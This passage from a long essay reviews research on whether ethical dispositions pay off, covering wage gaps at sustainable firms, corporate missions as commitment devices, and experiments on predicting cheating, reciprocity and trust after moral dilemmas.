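The same-worker comparison rules out fixed differences in ability as an explanation for the pay gap. Krueger and colleagues also found that people in sustainable sectors did not work shorter hours or catch up through faster pay rises, and that firms paid more in years when bad news damaged their reputations. However, they do not describe any single test as decisive, and nobody assigned workers to sectors at random. Workers probably do prefer sustainable employers, but the evidence does not prove that this preference causes the whole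 gap.

A wage gap also cannot show that workers trust these employers more. Someone may accept less pay at a wind-power company because she likes its work, and still insist on a written contract for every hour. Supporting Frank's argument about commitment would require evidence that people rely on ethical firms in situations where they would not rely on other firms.

### Integrity on the website and integrity at work

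Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales came closer to this question in *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015). They compared the values that large American companies advertise with employees' survey answers about whether their managers were trustworthy and ethical. Advertised values had no apparent connection with performance, but firms performed better when employees thought their managers had integrity. One would expect this pattern if any firm can copy a slogan but few managers can deceive their own staff for years. It is still a correlation, and success may itself make managers look trustworthy, because a profitable firm can more easily keep its promises.

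Field experiments can establish cause, but usually only for short jobs. Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List (2019) set up a firm and varied what it told job seekers. Describing the work as socially oriented raised the number of applicants by 25 per cent, about as much as raising the wage by 36 per cent, and it attracted people who worked faster and better. The blog post *Will workers "pay" to work for a good cause?* (2015) reports a field study by Douglas Frank and Craig Smith of workers on Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. About half would accept 12 to 18 per cent less pay for tasks that helped a socially responsible organisation. The other half would not, so the size of the advantage depends on whom a firm needs to hire.

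A mission can also make staff behave worse. List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 3,000 workers for a later experiment and found that about 20 per cent more of them shirked when the firm added a charitable cause. They attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done good allow themselves a lapse elsewhere. Bénabou and Tirole (2010), in *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility*, describe the same pattern in laboratory work on prejudice, where people were more likely to express a stereotyped view after they had been given a chance to show they were unbiased.

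Charity may therefore be a poor sign of honesty in both firms and people. Bénabou and Tirole add that the more someone publicises a good deed, the more observers attribute it to a wish to look good. An employer that wants people to trust its unwritten promises would do better to show that it has kept such promises when doing so was expensive.

### Owners who bind themselves to a mission

In their own model, Albuquerque and Cabral examine whether owners who care only about profit could earn more by committing their firm to something else. Two competing firms each choose a mission, which the other can see, and then choose between an old, dirty technology and a clean one. The clean technology is cheaper if both adopt it, as when two carmakers share the benefits of a network of charging stations. A firm that switches alone has such high costs that it loses the whole market. Albuquerque and Cabral's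 example costs give the profits below, multiplied by 72 to make them whole numbers.

| Own firm's profit | Rival adopts clean technology | Rival keeps old technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopts clean technology** | 6 | 0 |
| **Keeps old technology** | 9 | 4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so two firms that pursue only profit keep the old technology and earn 4 each. Now suppose that both commit to a mission that makes clean technology worth an extra 3.5 to them. If the rival adopts clean technology, a firm gets 9.5 from adopting it too and 9 from keeping the old technology. If the rival does not, the firm gets 3.5 from adopting it and 4 from keeping the old technology. Each firm therefore does best by matching the other. Both can then switch and earn a profit of 6 each, so the owners can make more profit by committing to care about something else as well.

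With these numbers, the extra value has to be between 3 and 4. A weaker mission would not stop a firm from exploiting a clean rival, and a stronger one would make it adopt the clean technology even when doing so ruined the firm. In the running example no fixed value would work, because it would have to be more than 2 to stop a firm from cheating and less than 2 to stop it from cooperating with a cheat. A principled agent avoids this problem because her concern for her partner depends on what the partner does.

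A mission also achieves nothing here if only one firm has it. The rival still prefers the old technology, and the firm with the mission then prefers it too. But if one firm announces its mission before the other chooses, the other's best reply is to adopt one as well. Albuquerque and Cabral reach a similar result for wages when customers judge an industry by its worst employer. In their model of suppliers preparing for disruption, by contrast, a moderate mission benefits a firm whatever the other firm does.

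This assumes that the owners cannot take the mission back. They still care only about profit, and once the rival has committed to clean technology, they would rather earn 9 than 6. If they can quietly tell the manager to forget the mission, the rival will expect them to, and the dilemma returns. Albuquerque and Cabral recognise the same weakness in older models, in which owners hire managers on contracts that reward something other than profit. They suggest that public mission statements, ideally backed by a shareholder vote, are harder to abandon. Owners can also appoint directors known for their views or attract investors who share the mission, as the shoemaker Allbirds tried to do by advertising a "sustainable" share offering.

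The law helps only modestly. Reinhardt and colleagues explain that American courts rarely second-guess a manager who can claim a plausible link between his decision and future profits. One court let Occidental Petroleum spend $120 million, nearly half a year's profit, on an art museum named after its chief executive. A company may also write wider aims into its charter, as the New York Times has done. These rules allow a manager to act on his conscience or on a whim, but they do not make him keep a promise to a rival or an employee when the owners change their minds.

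If the people who make a firm's commitment can also cancel it, the firm has only a contract with itself, and a partner should trust it as far as she would trust any opportunist with something to lose. A firm comes closer to having a disposition when the commitment rests with people who would keep it for their own reasons and whom the owners cannot easily overrule or replace. Frank and Pettit propose several ways to move toward this, including recruiting and training staff with professional standards, giving affected outsiders a voice in decisions, and publishing internal deliberations after a delay.

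Albuquerque and Cabral concede that an observer cannot tell a sincere owner from a strategic one by their missions, because both support the same one. An employee or supplier can learn more from whether the firm keeps a promise that has become expensive and that it could break without outsiders noticing. By then, however, the employee or supplier has usually already relied on the promise.

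## How well people can tell who will cheat

Frank's argument works only if people can judge a partner's character before they rely on him. In 1993 he and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this. Ninety-nine strangers talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that each would then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. The payoffs were $3, $2, $1 and $0, half those of the running example. After the conversation, everyone predicted what the other two would do.

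Anyone who planned to defect had a reason to hide it, yet the participants predicted one another's choices more accurately than chance.

Chance accuracy in such an experiment is usually above 50 per cent. If 70 per cent of people cooperate, a guesser who predicts cooperation 70 per cent of the time without looking at anyone will be right 58 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore compare the number of correct guesses with the number expected by chance, given how often people cooperate and how often guessers predict it.

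### Promises

Participants in the 1993 experiment could promise to cooperate, although nobody could enforce the promise. A companion paper, *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993), shows how much promises affect behaviour. In it, 267 students played the same game under different rules. Among students of subjects other than economics, 25.9 per cent of choices were defections when the students could make promises, and 47.3 per cent when they could not. For economics students, the figures were 28.6 and 71.8 per cent. Time to talk mattered much less. Allowing up to 30 minutes of conversation instead of ten lowered the likelihood of defection by an estimated 9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Allowing both the longer conversation and promises lowered it by 33 points.

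An opportunist has no reason to keep an unenforceable promise, so the drop suggests that many students disliked breaking their word. But when Frank and colleagues recorded some of the conversations, they found that every student had promised every partner to cooperate, so the promises alone could not reveal who would keep them. If people can tell sincere promises from false ones, they must be using something other than the words. They may be using facial expressions. In a later experiment by Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt (2012), people who smiled more while promising to cooperate were more likely to keep their promise than people who showed contempt.

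The students were also consistent, with 78 per cent making the same choice with both partners, as one would expect if people bring a settled disposition to the game. However, an observer could beat chance without perceiving that disposition, just by knowing a partner's sex and subject. In the companion study, men were about 24 percentage points more likely to defect than women, and economics students about 17 points more likely than others.

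### Six experiments combined

*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) combined the 1993 experiment with five others of similar design. Two were replications, by Jeannette Brosig (2002) and by Reed and colleagues, and three were new. The 702 participants made 1,368 predictions after talking for 10 to 30 minutes in groups of two to four. All knew that a game would follow.

Sparks and colleagues measured accuracy with an odds ratio. Suppose that people predict cooperation for 60 of every 100 partners who go on to cooperate, and for 40 of every 100 who go on to defect. The odds of predicting cooperation are 60 to 40, or 1.5, for cooperators and 40 to 60, or about 0.67, for defectors. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25. If predictions were unrelated to what partners did, the ratio would be 1.

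| Experiment | Group size | Minutes of talk | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 2 | 10 | 2.58 | 1.67 to 4.00 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 3 or 4 | 25 | 0.90 | 0.47 to 1.73 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 3 | 30 | 2.19 | 1.03 to 4.64 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 2 or 3 | 10 to 20 | 4.00 | 1.69 to 9.50 |
| All six combined | 2 to 4 | 10 to 30 | 2.19 | 1.34 to 3.57 |

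The combined ratio of 2.19 is close to the ratio in the 60-and-40 example, reliably above chance but far from perfect accuracy. Sparks and colleagues left out participants who had openly said they would defect. Including them would have raised the estimate, because their partners believed them in all known cases.

By a standard measure, about 79 per cent of the variation in results comes from real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error. The figure of 2.19 is therefore an average over different situations, and people probably read each other better in some than in others. Study 1, which had the largest groups, found no accuracy. Sparks and colleagues tentatively suggest that people learn less about each partner when they have to divide their attention.

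The highest ratio comes from study 3, the only one in which participants' choices were not secret. Those participants had reputations to protect, so their choices are weaker evidence about conscience. Without that study, the combined ratio is 1.99. Sparks and colleagues point out that students who have just talked to others at the same university may behave as if others could find out what they chose, even when the experimenter has told them their choices are secret.

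### When nobody knows that a game is coming

Manson and colleagues gave no advance warning of the game. They recruited 105 students for a study called "Small Talk Among Strangers" and had them talk for ten minutes in same-sex groups of three. The students learned only afterward that they would play a one-shot dilemma, with payoffs in the same proportions as the running example. After choosing, they earned $1 for each correct guess about what the others had done.

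The students correctly guessed how a partner had chosen to treat them 109 times out of 206, compared with 108.1 expected by chance. Since 66 per cent of all choices were cooperative, a student who ignored the conversation and always guessed "cooperate" would have done considerably better than the average participant.

Manson and colleagues also showed recordings of the conversations to other students. Those who learned about the game before watching were right 213 times out of 411, against 206.6 expected by chance. Those who watched without knowing about it were right 228 times out of 409, against 210.4 expected by chance, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Nearly all of that small advantage came from viewers judging the opposite sex. Nobody had predicted this pattern, so it doesn't deserve much weight until a new study tests it.

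The players seem to have assumed that their partners acted as they did. In 87 per cent of cases, a student's guess about a partner matched what she had just done to that partner. People who defect may prefer to believe that the other person also defected, or may assume that most people are like them. In Reed's experiment, by contrast, participants made their predictions before choosing.

Manson and colleagues found that students expected *more* cooperation from partners who scored higher on a questionnaire about callousness and manipulation, after controlling for the students' own choices. The effect was no longer statistically reliable when the analysis also included the partners' gestures, so it may be due to chance. But it is what we would expect if callous and manipulative people can pass as cooperative.

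Several things could explain why people do better when they know about the game. The simplest is that a person who has never heard of the game has no plan to conceal. Once he knows about it, he has to decide whether to cheat, and if he makes a false promise, his face or voice may reveal the lie. Manson and colleagues describe this as detecting liars, a different task from detecting defectors. If his partner knows about the game too, she knows what to find out and can ask him.

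Many people cooperate if they expect their partners to, and Fehr and Fischbacher argue that this conditional cooperation makes choices predictable. Two people who have had a friendly talk and agreed to cooperate may both do so and both predict it, while two who disliked each other may both defect and predict that. Their predictions would be accurate because the conversation shaped both choices, even if neither had learned anything about the other's general character.

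The announced game is nevertheless the fairer test of Frank's theory, because the candidate for the distant office knows that he is applying for a position of trust and makes promises in the interview. Business partners also make each other promises, though Frank and colleagues considered their conditions without promises closer to most real dilemmas, and pointed out that people seldom promise each other face to face not to drop litter.

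Advance warning of the game cannot be the whole explanation, because two other teams found that people predicted with some accuracy without it. Kikuchi and colleagues (1997) found this only among generally trusting participants. DeSteno and colleagues (2012) had strangers talk either face to face or through an online chat before an unannounced game in which each could give away some of their tokens. Those who met face to face predicted each other's gifts more accurately, which suggests that live contact conveys information that text does not.

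DeSteno and colleagues also reported four gestures as a possible cue. People who more often crossed their arms, leaned back, touched their hands and touched their faces gave less. When a humanoid robot made these gestures, participants expected it to give less as well, although a robot's gestures need not be related to its generosity. Manson and colleagues coded the same four gestures in their recordings and found no connection with defection. They note that DeSteno's team chose the four from a set of twelve because they fitted the data, with no theory of why those four should matter. Manson's recordings were also of groups of three, which may have obscured gestures that would mean more between two people.

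### Judging from a face

Frank expected emotion to show in a moving face and a live voice. Photographs are harder to judge, and people do worse with them. *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* reports two meta-analyses, published in 2021. The first compares faces and finds a correlation of 0.14 between how trustworthy people look and how trustworthy they are, so looks account for about 2 per cent of the differences in trustworthiness. The second measures the accuracy of individual observers and finds a correlation of 0.27. Observers were better at judging aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness than honesty or whether someone would return money, and these last two matter most to a business partner. The paper concludes that accuracy this modest is unlikely to be of practical use.

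Newer experiments also suggest that people are poor at judging trustworthiness from appearance. Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022), in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, paid participants according to how well they judged. In one study 131 students decided whom to trust, and in another 266 students predicted who was trustworthy. Neither the decisions nor the predictions were related to how the people in the photographs had behaved, whether the pictures showed hair and clothing or only the face. Lohse, Sanches Pages and Turiegano (2024), in *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced*, found that participants did only marginally better than random guessing in a prisoner's dilemma. They were better at spotting people who shared their own tendency to cooperate or defect.

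The setting of the picture may matter. In *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, raters predicted behaviour better than chance from photographs and short clips of players who were facing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player thinking about the dilemma may show something that he would not show in a passport photograph. The review *Can We Detect Cooperators by Looking at Their Face?* similarly concludes from the literature as a whole that people have a small but real ability to detect cooperators they have talked to or watched on video, and find it harder to learn anything from still pictures.

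### Is this accurate enough?

One test is Gauthier's condition, which compares *p*, the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other, with *q*, the probability that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one. The experiments allow rough estimates of both. The calculation below is simple arithmetic on the combined odds ratio and does not appear in any of the studies.

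This calculation assumes that people who cooperate in experiments are constrained maximisers and those who defect are straightforward maximisers. It also assumes that people meet at random and only once, that they misjudge both types equally often, and that two partners judge each other independently. On these assumptions, an odds ratio of 2.19 means that people judge about 60 per cent of their partners correctly. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other only if both judge correctly, so the chance of this, *p*, is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A straightforward maximiser succeeds whenever his partner misjudges him, so the chance of this, *q*, is 0.40, and *p*/*q* is about 0.9.

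That is too low for any prisoner's dilemma. Cheating a cooperator always yields more than mutual cooperation, so *p*/*q* has to exceed 1 even if there are hardly any cheats. People would need to judge more than 62 per cent of their partners correctly to reach that. In the running example with half the population constrained, *p*/*q* has to exceed 3, which requires judging about 79 per cent correctly.

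| Odds ratio | Share judged correctly | *p* | *q* | *p*/*q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 (bottom of the interval) | 54% | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.6 |
| 2.19 (all six experiments) | 60% | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.9 |
| 3.57 (top of the interval) | 65% | 0.43 | 0.35 | 1.2 |
| 14.4 (needed in the running example) | 79% | 0.63 | 0.21 | 3.0 |

At 60 per cent accuracy, with half the population constrained, constrained maximisers average 1.96 in the running example and straightforward maximisers average 2.8. Constrained maximisers would do slightly better by trusting nobody, which would earn them 2. Frank, Brosig and Reed all used payoffs with equivalent proportions, so the example is not an unusually harsh test. The result agrees with Fehr and Fischbacher's observation that selfish players earn more than conditional cooperators even when predictions are better than chance.

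The assumption of equal errors is certainly too simple. Participants predicted cooperation too often, so they recognised more cooperators but also trusted more defectors than that assumption implies. With the same odds ratio, someone who trusts 80 per cent of cooperators will trust about 65 per cent of defectors, and *p*/*q* rises to about 1. The running example requires *p*/*q* to be at least 2, so constraint is still not the better strategy there.

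The fuller version of the condition, which allows for one-sided mistakes between constrained maximisers, is slightly less demanding here. If half the population is constrained, people in the running example must be more than three times as likely to trust a constrained partner as a straightforward one. The measured ratio is 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, and people would have to be more than 75 per cent accurate to meet the condition.

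But in this version, 60 per cent accuracy would make constraint the better disposition in a half-constrained population if a partner gained more than five times what the cooperator gave up, rather than twice as much, as in the running example. Some real bargains are that productive. However, Manson and colleagues doubt that even the accuracy of their best-performing video viewers could have sustained one-shot cooperation during human evolution, under realistic assumptions about what partners gain and cooperators give up.

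Frank's own model is harder to test with an average. If its two signal curves are centred one standard deviation apart, an observer who uses the midpoint as a cutoff will be right about 70 per cent of the time, noticeably more often than participants in the experiments were. But principled agents can begin to spread in that model with a smaller gap, provided that a few of them look more honest than any opportunist can. An odds ratio averaged over everyone does not show whether such people exist. The best hint that they do is that Sparks and colleagues found some evidence that participants were more confident when they were right.

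All these experiments used small sums. Larger stakes could make people better or worse at telling who will cheat, because both cheats and their potential victims would try harder. Frank expected people to scrutinize others more carefully when cheats could do them more harm. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* adds that, by the same reasoning, people should put more effort into manipulation when they have more to gain by cheating.

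### What would make 60 per cent enough

Weak impressions can be more useful when there are several partners to choose from. The owner of the distant office has to judge the manager, but he can compare her with other candidates. An honest manager gains €500 a week from getting the job and a dishonest one gains €1,000, so honesty is the better disposition for a candidate only if it makes the owner more than twice as likely to hire her. If he judges each candidate separately, is right 60 per cent of the time and hires whoever seems honest, he hires 60 of every 100 honest candidates and 40 of every 100 dishonest ones. Honesty then makes a candidate only one and a half times as likely to be hired, which is not enough to make it the better disposition.

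If she instead has plenty of candidates, she can accept only the fifth who impress her most. In another illustrative calculation, where her impressions follow two overlapping bell curves as in Frank's model, she accepts about 27 of every 100 honest candidates and 13 of every 100 dishonest ones. Honesty is now barely the better strategy, although she is no better at reading people than before. But skilled mimics may be over-represented among the most impressive candidates.

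The freedom to refuse a deal helps less than one might expect. Orbell and colleagues (1994) describe a prisoner's dilemma in which players may decline to play, and declining pays more than mutual defection but less than mutual cooperation. A rational player, whether planning to cooperate or defect, will therefore play with someone who will probably cooperate and avoid someone who will probably defect. This means that cheats also look for honest partners and compete with honest people for them. The six experiments combined by Sparks and colleagues do not settle how well people would use this freedom. In the three new ones, participants could not refuse to play, and their answers to an unpaid question about whom they would like to play with again were only loosely related to their predictions.

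Being able to stop dealing with a cheat helps more. Suppose each pair can deal *n* times, a straightforward maximiser cheats at the first opportunity, and his victim then leaves, after which each of them earns 2 a round. Constrained maximisers who recognise each other gain in every round, while a cheat gains only once. In the running example with half the population constrained, the ratio *p*/*q* must then exceed 3/*n* instead of 3. With four rounds the threshold is 0.75, so the measured 0.9 is enough. But a patient opportunist would wait until the last round to cheat, so this helps mainly against impatient ones.

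Longer acquaintance might also improve the judgement itself. If a person is right 60 per cent of the time, and her mistakes on different occasions are unrelated, the majority of three impressions will be right 65 per cent of the time. With seventeen impressions, the figure rises to 80 per cent, just above what Gauthier's condition requires in the running example. Real impressions are not independent, because a man whose sincere manner deceives her on Monday will probably deceive her on Tuesday as well.

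The experiments provide little evidence that talking longer is enough to tell who will cheat. Brosig's participants talked for ten minutes and predicted better than those in study 2, who talked for thirty. The evidence about people who already knew each other is thin and contradictory. The few such pairs in Brosig's data always predicted each other correctly, while those in study 1 were right 70 per cent of the time, below the 74.5 per cent expected by chance.

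A longer relationship gives people a chance to see how the other person behaves, which a conversation does not. The raters in *Better-than-chance prediction* guessed again after learning what players had done in the first round, and these guesses were also better than chance. Conduct is harder to fake than a sincere manner, but a partner can learn about it only by taking a risk first or by hearing from someone who did.

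## Whether partners reward ethics or only reliability

Even if people could read one another's characters perfectly, the owner of a distant office would pay only for the part of her manager's character that stops him stealing from her. His kindness to his neighbours does not affect her finances. A visible disposition can therefore benefit the person who has it without being ethical.

### What a visible temper can earn

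In Frank's example, Smith didn't steal Jones's briefcase because he knew Jones would be angry enough to take him to court. That temper can also win Jones more than his share. In the €4 ultimatum game described earlier, both players get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. Suppose offers are in whole euros and the proposer knows the smallest sum the responder will accept.

| Smallest sum the responder accepts | Responder gets | Proposer keeps |
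|---|---|---|
| €1 | €1 | €3 |
| €2 | €2 | €2 |
| €3 | €3 | €1 |

The responder does best by demanding €3, which is no fairer than the €1 he would get without any commitment. A proposer who cares only about money gives in, because keeping €1 is better than getting nothing. In a simplified model of this kind, Akdeniz and van Veelen find that selection favours responders with ever higher demands. Their real-life example is a mafia boss who destroys businesses that pay too little protection money. His readiness to do so makes other owners pay more, although he may be much richer than they are and the destruction benefits nobody.

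Two people with such tempers do badly together. If a proposer who will never offer more than €1 meets a responder who will never accept less than €3, both get nothing. Khan's *A commitment account of norm externalisation* cites Schelling's example of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly tearing off his steering wheel, but if both drivers do it, they crash.

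### Why the order of moves matters

Most models of the evolution of cooperation use the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players move at once. Akdeniz and van Veelen prefer sequential games, such as the ultimatum and trust games, because they think these better match how humans make a living. People plan ahead, divide work and rely on one another to finish it, which creates opportunities to cheat that other species rarely have. Group life and repeated encounters with the same partners do not alone explain why human morality is so much more elaborate, because many other primates have both.

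In a sequential game, the second player's disposition can change what the first player does. People make better offers to someone known to reject low ones, just as they entrust money to someone known to be honest, so vengefulness can evolve in the same way as honesty.

Experiments suggest that people respond to what the first player has done. Responders reject fewer unequal offers when a computer generated them, and fewer when the proposer's only alternative was even more unequal. Some reject an offer even when they lose their own share and the proposer keeps theirs, which makes the outcome less equal. Anger at the proposer could explain all of these results, while a fixed dislike of inequality explains none of them. Similarly, trustees return more when the trustor chose to send the money than when they received the same sum without anyone choosing to send it.

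Repeated dealings can lead even an opportunist to act honestly or take revenge, but commitment can also work in a single meeting. Some researchers think that people punish and return money in one-shot experiments out of habits formed in repeated dealings. Akdeniz and van Veelen reply that people are quite good at telling whether a game is likely to continue. They add that chances to save or betray a friend may come too rarely for the prospect of future dealings to keep people loyal.

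Commitment affects existing partners as well as people who are still choosing one, and the two effects can favour opposite traits:

| Disposition | Effect on a partner who cannot leave | Effect on someone choosing a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Returns money entrusted to him | Makes her willing to send it | Makes her choose him |
| Rejects low offers | Makes her offer more | Makes her choose someone less demanding |
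| Takes revenge only on cheats | Deters her from cheating | Deters cheats but not honest partners |

Partner choice therefore works against extortion only where people can leave. A shopkeeper who could easily move to another city would have less to fear from the mafia boss. Partner choice also doesn't guarantee fairness, since a responder can win the deal by accepting €1, which is less than half.

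An experiment by Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson compared threats with promises. One player could invest 60 kronor, which grew to 100. The other player proposed how to divide the 100, and the investor could accept or reject it. When investors could threaten to reject low offers, they received higher offers and more of them invested. Allowing the other player to make promises worked even better, and the players who made promises kept them. The investor's threat protects her only if the other player believes it, but when he makes a promise, he assures her in advance that she won't need to threaten him.

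People can also fake a temper. In a study by Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, responders in an ultimatum game demanded more when future proposers could see which offers they had rejected. Some were evidently building a reputation for toughness. But responders also rejected low offers when nobody would find out, so at least part of the toughness was real.

### Exploiting people who always cooperate

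Vengefulness at least deters cheats. Danielson's *Artificial Morality* (1992) described an agent, the reciprocal cooperator, that is reliable toward most of its partners but exploits the most generous ones. Gauthier's constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone it expects to cooperate. The reciprocal cooperator also checks whether its partner would cooperate even with a defector, and if so, it defects and gets the payoff of 6.

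The table gives each agent's payoff in the running example when everyone can see everyone else's disposition.

| Agent | With an unconditional cooperator | With a constrained maximiser | With a reciprocal cooperator | With an opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained maximiser | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Opportunist | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

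With perfect visibility, the reciprocal cooperator never does worse than the constrained maximiser, and she does better whenever she meets an unconditional cooperator, whom she cheats for being too trusting. If one person in ten cooperates unconditionally and there are no opportunists, she averages 4.2 and the constrained maximiser averages 4. Constrained maximisers have no reason to shun her, because she treats them well.

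The reciprocal cooperator's ruthlessness may even protect the other cooperators. In a population of only constrained maximisers and unconditional cooperators, everyone earns 4, so unconditional cooperators can gradually become more common. Once they make up more than half the population, a new opportunist will average more than 4 and start to spread. Reciprocal cooperators make unconditional cooperation unprofitable, so it disappears before opportunists can exploit it.

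The reciprocal cooperator's advantage depends on other people tolerating her exploitation of the naive. Suppose some of the other cooperators refuse to deal with anyone who does this, so both sides of each refused deal get 2. If a tenth of the population cooperates unconditionally, she loses her advantage when more than one in nine of the remaining people refuse her. But each person who refuses her gets 2 less than he could have, since she would have cooperated with him. The naive are therefore safe only if enough people care how they are treated and will accept a loss to act on it. The reciprocal cooperator also needs to know more than the constrained maximiser does, because she must predict both whether a partner will cooperate and what he would do if she did not.

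### People with nothing to offer

An unconditional cooperator at least has something to trade, but some people are too poor, too ill or too far away to offer a partner anything. They cannot reward an agent that cares about them, or penalize one that doesn't by refusing to deal with it. Gauthier accepted in 1986 that a morality based on mutual benefit excludes animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities.

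Akdeniz and van Veelen use an "insurance game" to show how commitment can support caring for a friend. Each of two friends is either lucky and gets 3, or unlucky and gets 0. If only one is lucky, he can share, which leaves both with 2. Once he knows he is lucky, he does better by keeping the 3. But if each is lucky half the time, independently of the other, two friends committed to sharing average 1.75 each, compared with 1.5 if neither shares. People therefore have reason to look for friends who truly care about them.

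If one friend is lucky less often while the other is still lucky half the time, the luckier friend gains from the arrangement only if the other is lucky more than a third of the time. If the other is never lucky, the luckier friend averages 1 by sharing and 1.5 by refusing. A commitment made when their prospects were similar protects a friend who later falls ill, but someone who was ill from the start would not find a partner this way.

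Real friendships are more generous than this calculation suggests. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that people help friends who will probably never be able to repay them, and that the helpers explain this by saying "you would have done the same for me". In the Maasai relationship called *osotua*, partners give only when the other is in need, even if the same partner always does the giving. But both cases begin with a bond between two people, which a stranger does not have.

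People's anger at unfair treatment may also protect outsiders less. In a study by Helen Bernhard and colleagues, bystanders could punish someone who had treated another person unfairly, and their decision depended on whether the victim belonged to their own group. Akdeniz and van Veelen interpret this as a commitment to stand up for fellow members.

One reply is that people experience many moral rules as binding on everyone. Khan argues that someone who publicly says an act is wrong commits herself not to do it, and that such rules help cooperators find one another. A man who thinks theft is wrong may seem a safer partner than one who only dislikes stealing from his friends, because friendships can end. But a rule that binds everyone may still protect only some people. Members of a group may all believe that each of them must be loyal to the group and never deceive another member, while feeling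 free to deceive outsiders.

*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model in which people first decide whether to contribute to a common project, and observers then decide whom to trust. Patient people are more likely both to contribute and to repay trust later, so a contribution is evidence of trustworthiness. Trust in the model depends on how much the contributor gives up, not on how much the public benefits, so a display of loyalty that helps nobody can earn as much trust as a good deed.

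### Whom people trust in experiments

The experimental evidence favours ethics more. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, asked whether people trust those who refuse to sacrifice one person to save several. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pushes a large stranger onto the track. Participants read another person's answer and one-sentence reason, then played a trust game in which they could send that person money.

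The table shows what share of their money participants sent, on average, to people who had rejected the killing and to people who had endorsed it. The effect size is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Researchers usually call an effect size of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| Dilemma | Participants | Sent to those who rejected the killing | Sent to those who endorsed it | Effect size |
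|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, hypothetical money | 219 | 63% | 40% | 0.73 |
| Footbridge, real money | 144 | 59% | 40% | 0.46 |
| Trapdoor drops the stranger onto the track | 101 | 67% | 56% | 0.30 |
| Switch sends the trolley toward one worker | 122 | 53% | 59% | 0.17 (not statistically significant) |
| Trapped soldier begs not to be left to torturers | 145 | 51% | 64% | 0.33 |

In the hypothetical footbridge game, 80 per cent of participants preferred to play with the person who had refused to push. When Everett and colleagues repeated the real-money version with more participants, the effect size fell to 0.31. The refuser lost his advantage in the switch dilemma, where the one worker dies as a side effect of saving the others and isn't used to stop the trolley. In the larger study, 64 per cent preferred to play with the person who would pull the switch.

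These results count against the idea that people care only about how a partner treats them, since the stranger on the bridge plays no part in the trust game. But participants may have taken a partner's treatment of the stranger as evidence of how that partner would treat them. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked Molly Crockett whether people like those who follow moral rules or simply like those they can trust. She answered that people cannot see inside one another's heads, so they infer trustworthiness from the judgments others make.

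Trust and moral approval diverged in the soldier's dilemma, in which a soldier's comrades cannot free him and their leader can spare him torture only by killing him. Participants rated the person who refused to kill him as more moral, with an effect size of 0.47, but sent more money to the person who would kill him. In a Newswise press release, David Pizarro explained that people like those who follow moral rules because the rules tend to protect other people's wishes. He added that people look for partners who will "treat us with unwavering loyalty and respect", a preference that does not require the partner to treat anyone else that way.

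FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in a public database of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the main finding, by Dries Bostyn and Arne Roets (2017), and records it as successful. Bostyn and Roets also tested whether people who rejected the sacrifice deserved the extra trust. Those people cooperated more in a public goods game, in which players contribute to a common fund, but did not return more in trust games. If the trust is often mistaken, experience could teach people to withdraw it.

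The effect also depends on who is judging. In the original footbridge studies, the minority who would have pushed the stranger generally trusted people who would push and people who would refuse about equally. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023) varied several features of the dilemmas and found that participants' own moral views mattered much more than these features did. Participants preferred people who agreed with them about whether to accept the sacrifice, which suggests that trust depends partly on shared ethics.

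Concern for outsiders can even be a disadvantage. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett et al., 2018) reported four studies with 2,086 participants. Some of the studies compared people who gave everyone's welfare equal weight with people who favoured those close to them. Participants preferred those who favoured people close to them as friends or spouses, but not as political leaders. This makes sense if participants expected to benefit from a friend's partiality but not from a leader's.

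### Helping without checking the cost

People may also judge how someone reaches a decision. In an ordinary week, a manager who weighs each chance to steal may behave exactly like one who never considers stealing. They will behave differently in a week when they could steal €10,000, so the owner has good reason to prefer the manager who never considers it.

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments on whether people help without weighing the cost in order to appear trustworthy. In the first, participants could find out exactly how much helping another person would cost them before deciding. The second measured how long they spent considering the cost. Participants calculated less when others could observe how they decided. Observers placed more trust in people who helped without calculating than in people who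 calculated first, and the uncalculating helpers did turn out to be more trustworthy.

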